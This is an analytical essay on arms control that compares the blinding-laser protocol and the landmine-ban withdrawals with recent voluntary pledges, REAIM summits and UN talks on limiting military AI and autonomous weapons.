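Armed forces use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. By the early 1990s some were also developing portable lasers that could burn out a soldier's retinas. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, counted about a dozen American laser weapon projects and proposals, of which the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS) was the first to reach production. The LCMS, which fitted on an M16 rifle, was officially meant to disable enemy optical equipment, but it could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, promising in a leaflet that it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

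In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Louise Doswald-Beck, then a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how the ban came about. Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference in 1986 to declare blinding lasers illegal. A few governments interested in the weapons opposed the proposal, and most others thought the subject was science fiction. Opponents of regulation later argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. The ICRC held four meetings of experts on the subject and published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

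At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose a protocol altogether. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". Human Rights Watch (1995) reported that the US government approved a contract for LCMS prototypes on 31 August. The next day the Pentagon announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind and would support an international ban. It cancelled the LCMS in October.

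The parties to the CCW adopted the ban as a protocol on 13 October 1995. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, even if blinding is only one of a weapon's functions. It exempts blindness that other military lasers cause incidentally, including lasers aimed at optical equipment. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the final text does not ban production. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the protocol also allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons, and it has no procedure for checking compliance.

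The Dutch government's treaty register lists 110 parties to the protocol banning blinding lasers (Overheid.nl, *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions*). France and China joined in 1998, the United Kingdom, Russia and India in 1999, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2009. Crootof wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015) that no party had violated the protocol and no state had used a blinding laser in armed conflict. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, judged in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that the ban had worked "remarkably well". Use would leave blinded soldiers as evidence, but nobody can be as confident that no army has such a weapon in storage.

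### Why the major powers agreed

They gave up little by accepting the ban. When the US Senate considered the protocol, the Pentagon said it had no "plans or desire" to develop or use blinding lasers, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008). The protocol even helped the armed forces by confirming that their other lasers were legal. These included "dazzlers", which American troops in Iraq shone at approaching drivers as a warning. A dazzler can stop someone from aiming, so an army that had one had little need for a laser that blinds permanently. Fifty-one members of Congress had also pressed for a ban in a letter to the secretary of defense.

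Blinding lasers may have had military value. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people, yet by 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and Special Operations Command had all drawn up requirements for small laser systems. Armies stop improving a weapon once governments ban it, so it looks less valuable than it might have become. That makes low military value a little too easy an explanation in hindsight.

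Fear that blinding lasers would spread also helped secure the ban. The ICRC told the conference that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and one of its expert meetings had estimated that rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* argues that this reasoning helped convince militaries they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the ban and may overrate the argument's influence, but Doswald-Beck also found that news of the Norinco and LCMS lasers ended many governments' indifference.

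American officials could have taken the Chinese laser as a reason to keep developing their own. In 1994 Brigadier General Jack Nix had told a classified conference that the threat of such weapons "will not go away" and that the United States must keep developing lasers, but his argument lost. In the assurance game, a country gains less from being the only one to arm when the weapon is cheap and easy to copy, because others will soon have it too. The country therefore needs less confidence in its rival's restraint before it holds back itself.

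China had expressed no opinion on a laser protocol before the conference, but once there it surprisingly objected that a German draft was too weak. The draft banned only orders to blind people, and China argued that soldiers might blind people on their own initiative. Norinco apparently withdrew its laser from the market. This is some evidence against the American commission's view that Chinese promises on autonomous weapons would probably be empty, but it is weak because China also gave up very little. Stop Killer Robots (2014) adds that the states expected to oppose the ban kept quiet as the conference went on, which was enough for supporters because the conference decided by consensus.

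### The landmine ban and the five withdrawals

The conference that adopted the laser protocol had met mainly to tighten the rules on landmines, but its talks on landmines ended in deadlock. Governments that wanted a full ban then negotiated one outside the CCW, where a single objection could not block it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). It outlaws the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, and it had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

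The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The US said it still needed mines to defend South Korea, but for years it followed most of the treaty's rules. Abramson finds that the US used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Because this restraint was only a matter of policy, Pete Hegseth was able to end it with a memo in December 2025. The memo cancelled the restrictive policy of 2022, removed its geographic limits and let senior commanders decide when to use mines that deactivate themselves.

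A treaty was not much harder to leave.

| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Treaty on 18 March 2025. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their countries had to consider every measure that would strengthen deterrence and defence, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland's government followed two weeks later. President Alexander Stubb defended the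 decision, arguing that Russia's 2022 attack on Ukraine had made Finland's 1,300-kilometre eastern border far less secure, as the Kyiv Independent's *Finland votes to withdraw from landmine treaty, citing Russian threat* reports.

On 19 June the Finnish parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave, according to Opanasenko's *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Lithuania's parliament had done so in May, and those of Estonia, Latvia and Poland also approved withdrawal. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities* reports that Finland has promised to keep to the rest of the law of war and to go on supporting mine clearance abroad.

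Humanitarian organisations objected strongly to the withdrawals. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that withdrawal will endanger civilians without making the countries that leave safer. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments to recommit to ending the production, use and transfer of mines. At the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered too weak.

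Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals cannot have caused the rise, since none took effect before 27 December and the increase came mainly from Myanmar and Syria, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). But the figures do show the harm mines cause where armies and armed groups use them, and critics fear that more countries will now regard the weapon as normal.

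### How much "Russia is not bound" explains

Russia was not bound by the treaty when the Baltic states joined between 2003 and 2005, or when Finland and Poland joined in 2012. It is still not bound, which is a common argument for leaving, but this cannot be the whole reason these five countries left.

The two-thirds threshold doesn't help explain their restraint either, because the five governments knew they were giup mines while Russia kept its own. Their choice makes sense if they thought the benefits of restraint outweighed the military disadvantage, which was small while an invasion seemed unlikely. The Baltic states also joined the treaty at around the time they joined the EU and NATO, most of whose members had already banned mines, and a good reputation with those allies was probably valuable.

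The invasion of Ukraine made restraint riskier. A defender of the withdrawals could reasonably say that an enemy's freedom to use mines matters only once a country expects to fight that enemy, so the argument that Russia is not bound also depends on the claim that Russia might attack. The official statements mostly make that second claim. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, did speak of "a race for security", but fear of invasion is reason enough to want mines that would slow an invader. A country need not also think that every Russian loss is a Polish gain, so zero-sum framing adds nothing to the explanation.

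The treaty's exit rules may have hurried the decision. Abramson explains that members can withdraw only if they are not engaged in armed conflict, and that they cannot suspend the treaty. Ukraine announced a suspension in July 2025 anyway, and the other parties rejected it. The withdrawal rule should stop members from abandoning the ban during a war, when civilians most need it. But it also gives a government that thinks it might need mines in a future war a reason to leave before that war starts.

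All five countries are also parties to the laser protocol, and the Dutch register records no withdrawal by any of them. They presumably distrust their neighbour Russia as much over lasers as over landmines. One difference is that Russia is also a party to the laser protocol, but no inspections check whether it complies. The more important difference is probably that nobody in Helsinki or Warsaw thinks blinding lasers would help to stop an invasion.

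### What made one limit last longer

CNAS compares many attempts at arms control, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties, and attributes their success or failure to how much states want a limit and how easily they can make it work. States want a limit more if the weapon has little military value or seems especially horrible. A limit is easier to make work if the rule is simple, states can tell whether others are keeping it, and only a few countries have to agree. Bans on all use of a weapon tend to last longer than rules that forbid only some uses. Before the Second World War, for example, states tried to regulate submarine warfare and the bombing of cities without banning submarines or bombers, and the limits collapsed once the fighting spread.

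CNAS also finds that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to whether states obey it. In wartime, fear of retaliation matters more. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with gas.

The landmine ban is simple and complete, and mines are at least as notorious as blinding lasers, so on those points it should have been more durable than the laser ban. The stigma restrained the United States for two decades without a treaty obligation, but it did not restrain governments that thought they might have to defend a long border at short notice. The treaty still permits anti-vehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. These governments evidently did not think those substitutes were good enough, whereas armies accepted dazzlers as a substitute for blinding lasers. Some delegations at the 2025 meeting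 denied that anti-personnel mines had any military use that could justify the harm, so the five governments may have been wrong about the mines' value, but their belief in that value drove the decision.

Verification explains little of the difference. Neither agreement provides for routine inspections, and the landmine treaty is the more transparent of the two, since its members must report on the destruction of their stockpiles. The five countries that left it did not do so because they had caught another member cheating. Verification matters most when a country will restrain itself only if its rival does too. Many limits on military AI would depend on that kind of reciprocity, though neither of these bans did.

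### What inspectors could check in military AI

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent instrument exists for AI. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that waits for an operator, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a system's future behaviour that other experts would all accept.

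Testing records would be useful but incomplete. A government could show a rival which tests a system had passed, and inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested software with one taken from a weapon in the field. The owner could still install a different version the next day. As remedies, CNAS considers permanent monitors that report any software change and chips whose code nobody can rewrite. But if an army installed a harmless update on the eve of a conflict, the monitor's alert could convince its rival that it was breaking the agreement. Many armies would also refuse to show an enemy the conditions in which their weapons fail, although future techniques might let inspectors check software without reading it.

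Other countries can observe some kinds of conduct without access to the software. CNAS suggests rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, which would leave each navy free to program its ships as it liked. Other countries cannot check behaviour that is hidden, such as that of AI advising a nuclear command. The wreckage of a target also seldom shows whether a person or a program chose it, which is the question that matters most for autonomous weapons.

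States could instead limit what they can see being deployed. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without autonomy. Cold War negotiators similarly banned whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried them. But such a ban forbids far more than the weapons people are worried about. Ukraine uses thousands of drones a day, so they are among the last weapons that it, or a country watching it, would give up.

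The remaining option is to monitor or restrict hardware. The most advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on specialised equipment, and in 2020 the United States used its control over such equipment to cut off the Chinese company Huawei's chip supply. Governments might therefore be able to track the large computing centres that train the most powerful models. Counting chips would be much less useful for monitoring cheap drones whose software needs little computing power, and export controls can push a rival into building its own chip industry.

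Under a narrow rule about how much a machine may decide for itself, armies would give up little they value, but others could hardly check compliance. A broad rule about visible equipment would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up much more. The laser negotiators avoided a similar problem by banning use and transfer, where violations were more likely to come to light, and leaving out production, but with AI even use is hard to see.

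### The case for AI arms control and the sceptics' reply

In *Precedent for Preemption*, written for delegates to the CCW, Human Rights Watch argues that states should ban fully autonomous weapons before they spread, as they did with blinding lasers. It expects these weapons to be cheap and to reach repressive governments and armed groups, and it quotes an open letter in which AI researchers called them the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It thinks a clear ban would settle disputes about what existing law allows and put pressure even on states that did not join. A narrow ban would not affect self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones, just as the laser protocol did not affect range-finders.

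Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, replied that the laser ban is a poor model. Drawing on her own study of past bans and a similar one by Sean Watts, she lists twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed, and finds that only one, an active campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The weapons are already in use, and nothing else can do their job where a person would react too slowly or could not survive. Nobody agrees on where "full" autonomy begins, and violations would be hard to detect. Human Rights Watch had conceded that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, might transform war, but said this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that this potential also makes states less willing to accept one.

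She is right that urgency does not make a ban feasible. But her list is less decisive than the score of one out of twelve suggests, because it draws on few historical bans and several of the conditions overlap. For example, an ineffective weapon is also unlikely to disrupt the military balance and probably has substitutes. Poison gas is a partial exception to the rule that states give up only weapons they do not need. CNAS notes that it has military value, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most states have refrained from using it.

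The fear of proliferation also applies less well to AI than Human Rights Watch hopes. Any advantage from blinding lasers would be brief if they spread, and armies could do without them. Remote control is an obvious substitute for autonomy, but an enemy can jam the radio link just when the army needs it. A government that expects jamming will want autonomous weapons even if it is certain that everyone else will soon have them.

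Neither side's argument applies to every limit on military AI. CNAS compares banning all military AI to banning "industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, but notes that states of that period did outlaw particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal AI arms control and see more immediate promise in exchanging information to build confidence. Crootof herself wants a treaty that would set rules on issues such as accountability and the spread of the weapons, since states may regulate what they refuse to ban. Such rules would restrict governments less than a ban, but rules that permit some uses and forbid others have a poor record in wartime.

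## Voluntary pledges on responsible military AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments that will not accept a treaty on military AI can still make voluntary pledges. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where officials, companies and researchers discussed how armed forces should use AI. More than 50 governments endorsed a short Call to Action, and the United States announced its Political Declaration at the same meeting. Neither text is legally binding, so a government risks little by endorsing one. If fear of falling behind were the main obstacle to limits on military AI, governments should have found these pledges easy to endorse. At first they did, but by February 2026 the United States had suspended work on its own declaration, and neither it nor China would endorse the latest summit text.

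### The US Political Declaration

Steene and Jenks (2023) set out the declaration's final text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped develop the declaration, which contains ten measures. States should have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with serious consequences, such as weapons. They should also take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use within the law of war. They should train the people who use or approve it, partly to counter automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking. Every system should have a well-defined purpose, and engineers should test it for that purpose throughout its life. Systems that keep learning in the field need monitoring in case their safety features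 degrade, and operators should be able to switch off a system that misbehaves.

These measures apply to everything from weapons to payroll software, and that breadth was part of the American case for guidelines over a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the US government thought a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature, too restrictive, and also too narrow, because it would not cover many military uses of AI. The Pentagon's most ambitious AI project at the time, a network for combining sensor data across the armed forces, is not a weapon by most definitions.

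The text covers a wide range of issues partly because it requires little of states. They should make their data and design methods "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that this gives nobody outside a country's defence establishment a right to inspect them. Endorsing states also promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate. They commit to minimising only "unintended" bias, since an army might want its promotion software to favour soldiers who speak foreign languages. Each of these qualifications is reasonable, but together they leave every government to judge its own conduct. None of the ten measures rules out a particular weapon or use.

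Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. The number had reached 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Pentagon news report that described the United States as leading the effort to build norms. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Libya among the new endorsers. Libya's inclusion suggests that the requirements for endorsement were not strict, although a declaration meant to spread good practices has to admit countries that do not yet follow them.

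By March 2024 there were 54 endorsing states. That month the State Department hosted their first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries, as Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports. They planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States in the chairs. Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, gives their subjects as assurance, accountability and oversight. (He dates the plenary to November 2024, but Akin's notice appeared in March.)

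There was no second plenary. Harjani writes that all efforts to advance the declaration paused when the US administration changed at the start of 2025, and Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* describes them as suspended despite "considerable traction among like-minded states". Neither mentions a formal withdrawal, and armies can continue testing their systems without these meetings. But without the regular dialogue the United States had promised, in which endorsing states would compare what they were doing, those states have little way of finding out whether the others meant what they said.

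### Who counts as responsible

The declaration does not mention China or Russia. In a fact sheet issued with it, the United States said that "responsible militaries will apply AI in ways that lower risk and bolster stability", but did not name any irresponsible ones. Officials drew the contrast more openly at the summit in The Hague. Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, an essay based on a panel there, reports that many state officials presented only some countries' military AI as responsible and treated all other countries' as automatically irresponsible. The essay links this to a belief in an "AI race" that a country must win by developing cutting-edge weapons.

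It names none of these officials, so it is better evidence of the mood at the summit than of any government's policy. The American commission's 2021 report remains the clearest official statement of the contrast. In 2025 an American delegation told the UN that the United States continued to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". The delegation was claiming that the United States did better than every other country, but not quite accusing any of them.

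The contrast with China was also awkward in February 2023, because China endorsed the Call to Action alongside the United States. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so it had no chance to endorse the document, and it has complained about its exclusion since.

The essay mainly objects, as others have, that "responsible" has no agreed meaning. It quotes the researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who found the concept "more or less an empty shell". The political theorist Elke Schwarz argued at the summit that responsibility should also include deciding when not to use AI, especially where lives are at stake, but the American declaration doesn't identify any such cases.

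Critics also fear that the label displaces binding law, because a government that does not want legal rules can publish a national code of conduct and appear to be acting. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told the summit that the main question was whether armed forces would use AI responsibly, and that if they would not, governments needed to consider binding rules. The essay's answer, for now, is no. The essay also argues that the label encourages people to see global rules as a zero-sum game with winners and losers, whereas binding rules would be a "win-win situation for everyone". That overstates the case, because a rule can leave every country better off than unrestricted competition would and still burden some much more than others, which gives those countries something to bargain over.

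Some governments dislike the label for nearly the opposite reason. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Iran's delegate called "responsible application" an ambiguous notion with "a selective and restrictive tendency", and insisted that a few countries must not monopolise new technologies. The label is vague enough that it could both restrict too little, as the essay warns, and be used by others to restrict Iran, as Iran fears.

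Defenders of the pledges reply that practical norms are better than none. CNAS conceded that the declaration was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework, but called it a "blueprint for a growing consensus". Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that armed forces are already fielding AI with haphazard policies or none, and want to learn how to use it safely and effectively. They add that UN talks on binding rules move so slowly that the talks may fall behind the technology. In the meantime, they argue, governments can share good practice and take steps to build confidence in one another, which reduces the danger without stopping anyone from using AI.

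This argument is most convincing for measures such as testing, which an army has reason to carry out whatever its rivals do. But a pledge should also matter least for those measures. It may still help an official who wants to insist on a test when money or time is short, as happened during the development of the V-22 Osprey. A pledge is much less useful where safety would require an army to give up something valuable, because it contains no means of making rivals do the same.

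The claim that voluntary pledges displaced a binding treaty is harder to support. Austria agreed to chair one of the American working groups and endorsed the 2026 summit text, but it also sponsored a UN resolution urging governments to finish preparing an agreement on autonomous weapons. Soon after the first summit, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty. It is also not clear that the United States would have accepted a treaty without the declaration. The American commission had opposed a ban two years earlier, and the next administration dropped the declaration without turning to binding law. The pledges may have made it easier for less committed governments to stop short of supporting a treaty, but nobody has shown which ones.

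### Three summits and three texts

REAIM began because the Netherlands wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies and researchers as well as diplomats. Each summit produced a document for governments to endorse. The figures for the first two come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

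| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

Endorsements fell sharply in 2026, though less than the first reports implied. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report from A Coruña, Waldersee (2026) put the number at 35 of the 85 attending states, or 41 percent. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45, so some governments evidently needed more time. If all 45 attended, just over half of the participants have now endorsed the document.

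The first two texts were general. Two scholars quoted in the Opinio Juris essay found the Call to Action "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures". In the Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) said it was time to put the earlier principles into practice and invited governments, companies and universities to take about twenty steps.

Several of these measures are specific enough for an outsider to ask whether a government has taken them. Under the document, states should conduct legal reviews of weapons that use AI, keep audit trails, and set up ways to report incidents. They should test each system against defined uses and train its operators before they use it in operations. The document encourages governments to appoint a central official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and to set clear chains of command so that a particular person answers for each operation. Software that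 advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. The document also warns that AI might advance faster than the methods for checking it, and mentions artificial superintelligence as a possible case.

Other steps are worded much more weakly. Governments should "consider" assessing risks before they deploy a system, and should share information about their policies "where consistent with national security". They might also explore visits to one another's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. Despite the weak wording, these steps could build the confidence that states in an assurance game need. But the United States, China and Russia have the most reason to reassure one another, and none of them endorsed the document.

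The drafters also had advice from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that reported in September 2025. They took note of its report and used its general principles, but RSIS finds only two of its five core recommendations in the text, those on anchoring military AI in ethics and international law and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The other three would have created something new:

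- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent forum for talks on military AI
- a central network of experts to help countries build up their knowledge and skills

RSIS does not find the omissions surprising. States with nuclear weapons do not want conditions on how they deploy them, as their votes on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear command (80/23) also showed. The other two ideas would require money and staff. The text does suggest regional centres of excellence and directories of contacts, which come fairly close to an expert network without committing anyone to pay for it. Fear of rivals may explain the nuclear omission, but reluctance to fund another international body is an older and more ordinary problem.

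### Testing the "prisoner's dilemma"

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted to put responsible restrictions in place but did not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. This is an obvious possible explanation for why so few governments signed that day, though Brekelmans was describing a general predicament and may not have meant it as one.

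The prisoner's dilemma fits the document badly. A government in that position should have refused to endorse the text, but the Netherlands endorsed it even though China had refused and Russia was not at the summit. The most likely reason is that endorsement committed the government to very little. The text has no legal force, and most of what it recommends, such as training operators before they use a system, is worth doing even if other countries don't. A government that found one of the steps dangerous could endorse the document and then ignore that step, since nobody would inspect its compliance.

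Brekelmans also said that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand". If they do, there is no dilemma, or at least a much milder one than he described.

The American record is also difficult to explain as a response to China's. China first declined to endorse a REAIM text in Seoul in 2024, and the United States endorsed that text anyway. If Washington's willingness had depended on Chinese restraint, it should have stepped back then. It stepped back only after a change of administration at home. (One could reply that Chinese military AI looked more threatening by 2026, which may be true, but it does not explain why American officials would fear a document with so little in it.)

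The best evidence for Brekelmans's view comes from Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process. She told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. This would be expected if governments fear constraint more as a pledge becomes more specific. But the discomfort could have other causes. A defence ministry without a system for legal reviews would have to build one, and a secretive ministry may dislike audit trails because they could reveal things to its own parliament.

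Several delegates, however, told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and doubt about the future of the relationship, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern that the United States might annex Greenland, as well as disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to endorse principles that the great powers might oppose. On this account, countries held back for fear of offending an ally, which has little to do with falling behind an enemy.

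Of NATO's 32 members, 24 are on the Spanish list, so most of the United States' NATO allies were willing to sign without it. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines also signed. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did not. All four feel directly threatened by Russia and depend heavily on American protection, and either factor could explain their absence. Neither explanation fits Ukraine, which was at war with Russia and needed American help more than any NATO member did, yet was among the first 35 to sign. Finland also signed, a month after leaving the landmine treaty because of Russia. The two decisions are consistent if Finland thought landmines would help it defend its border and saw no military disadvantage in promising to test its software.

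The list does not show which of the missing states attended or why they stayed off it, so it cannot establish why support fell. Delay probably contributed too. The hosts had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum while they waited. Still, the alliance explanation has advantages over the prisoner's dilemma, because delegates gave it themselves and it explains why support fell in 2026 and not before.

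### The General Assembly votes

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. Their first resolution, 79/239 in 2024, encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and led to a report by the Secretary-General that collected governments' views. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records the vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, as 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against.

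The United States voted for the 2024 UN resolution on military AI but against the 2025 one, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The main new element in the 2025 resolution (80/58) was a three-day informal meeting in Geneva. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

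Explaining its vote, the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution risked leading to global governance with centralised control over "a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". This objection is about sovereignty and does not depend on whether rivals would keep their promises or whether China would gain more than the United States.

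The objection looks exaggerated, since the resolution called only for governments to talk for three days and for UN officials to write a factual summary. The Dutch delegate told the committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint". But American officials had some reason to worry about where the talks would lead. According to Just Security, most governments at the Geneva meeting in June 2026 wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favoured a working group open to all member states. Such a group would still fall far short of command over American soldiers. Just Security also notes that the sponsors could require it to decide by consensus, which would give the United States a veto.

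Klare connects the American vote with President Trump's talk of a "race" to achieve global dominance in AI. This is plausible because a government that thinks it is winning a race has little reason to discuss limits. But the United States joined one rival, Russia, in voting against the resolution, while its other rival, China, voted for it. Hostility to UN authority explains more of what Washington did over the following months. It stayed away from the Geneva meeting and, for similar reasons, opposed putting new technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, another body open to all members.

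That hostility only partly explains the refusal at A Coruña, because REAIM is not a UN process. The Pathways to Action took note of both General Assembly resolutions, including the one the United States had just opposed, which may have been enough to deter American officials. The Pentagon had also issued its "speed wins" AI strategy only weeks before. The United States still sent a delegation to Spain, though Horowitz and Kahn say that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than those the two countries sent to Seoul. In Just Security's assessment, Washington has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a role for the UN.

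The rejection of the UN is only partial. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva in June 2026, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to fund it. In October the institute announced a forum on military AI under the same centre. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Geiss acknowledged that competition to lead on AI was a serious obstacle but said that concern about the technology was already shared across geopolitical blocs. Funding a research centre is a small commitment and does not oblige a donor to follow the centre's advice.

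Support for the resolutions has grown without American backing. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third one with 171 votes in favour, up from 166 in committee the year before. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). This goes further than an informal meeting but is not a negotiation. These majorities are easy to overrate, because a vote for more talks commits a government to even less than endorsing the Pathways to Action does. At least 122 of the states that supported the 2025 resolution are absent from the Spanish list of 45.

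### Plans for Nairobi

After the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether there would be another. In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, the first in Africa. Kenya had co-hosted the Seoul summit and organised regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and it endorsed the Pathways to Action. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the meeting would focus on putting responsible AI into practice, partly by helping countries build the necessary skills and institutions, according to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*.

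Harjani thinks the organisers need to explain what REAIM offers now that the General Assembly is discussing the same subject. He suggests it can work towards agreement on technical questions that do not suit an assembly of 193 governments, such as how to test military AI or how it affects commanders' decisions. He would not make a fourth document the main goal of the Nairobi summit. The summit could instead give companies, which diplomatic meetings often leave out, a permanent place in the discussion, and expand the regional consultations to train officials from more countries. He also suggests working groups to write guidelines on particular problems, an idea from the American declaration that other governments could still take up after Washington's departure.

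## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty would require much more of governments than the REAIM texts do. The parties to the CCW have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and by November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating binding rules. But they decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States objected. After an all-night session in Geneva, the parties agreed to work for two more years on a text that might not be binding. Both countries gave mainly legal reasons for their opposition, and the claim that they fear falling behind comes mostly from others.

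### Twelve years of talks

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and has met every year since.

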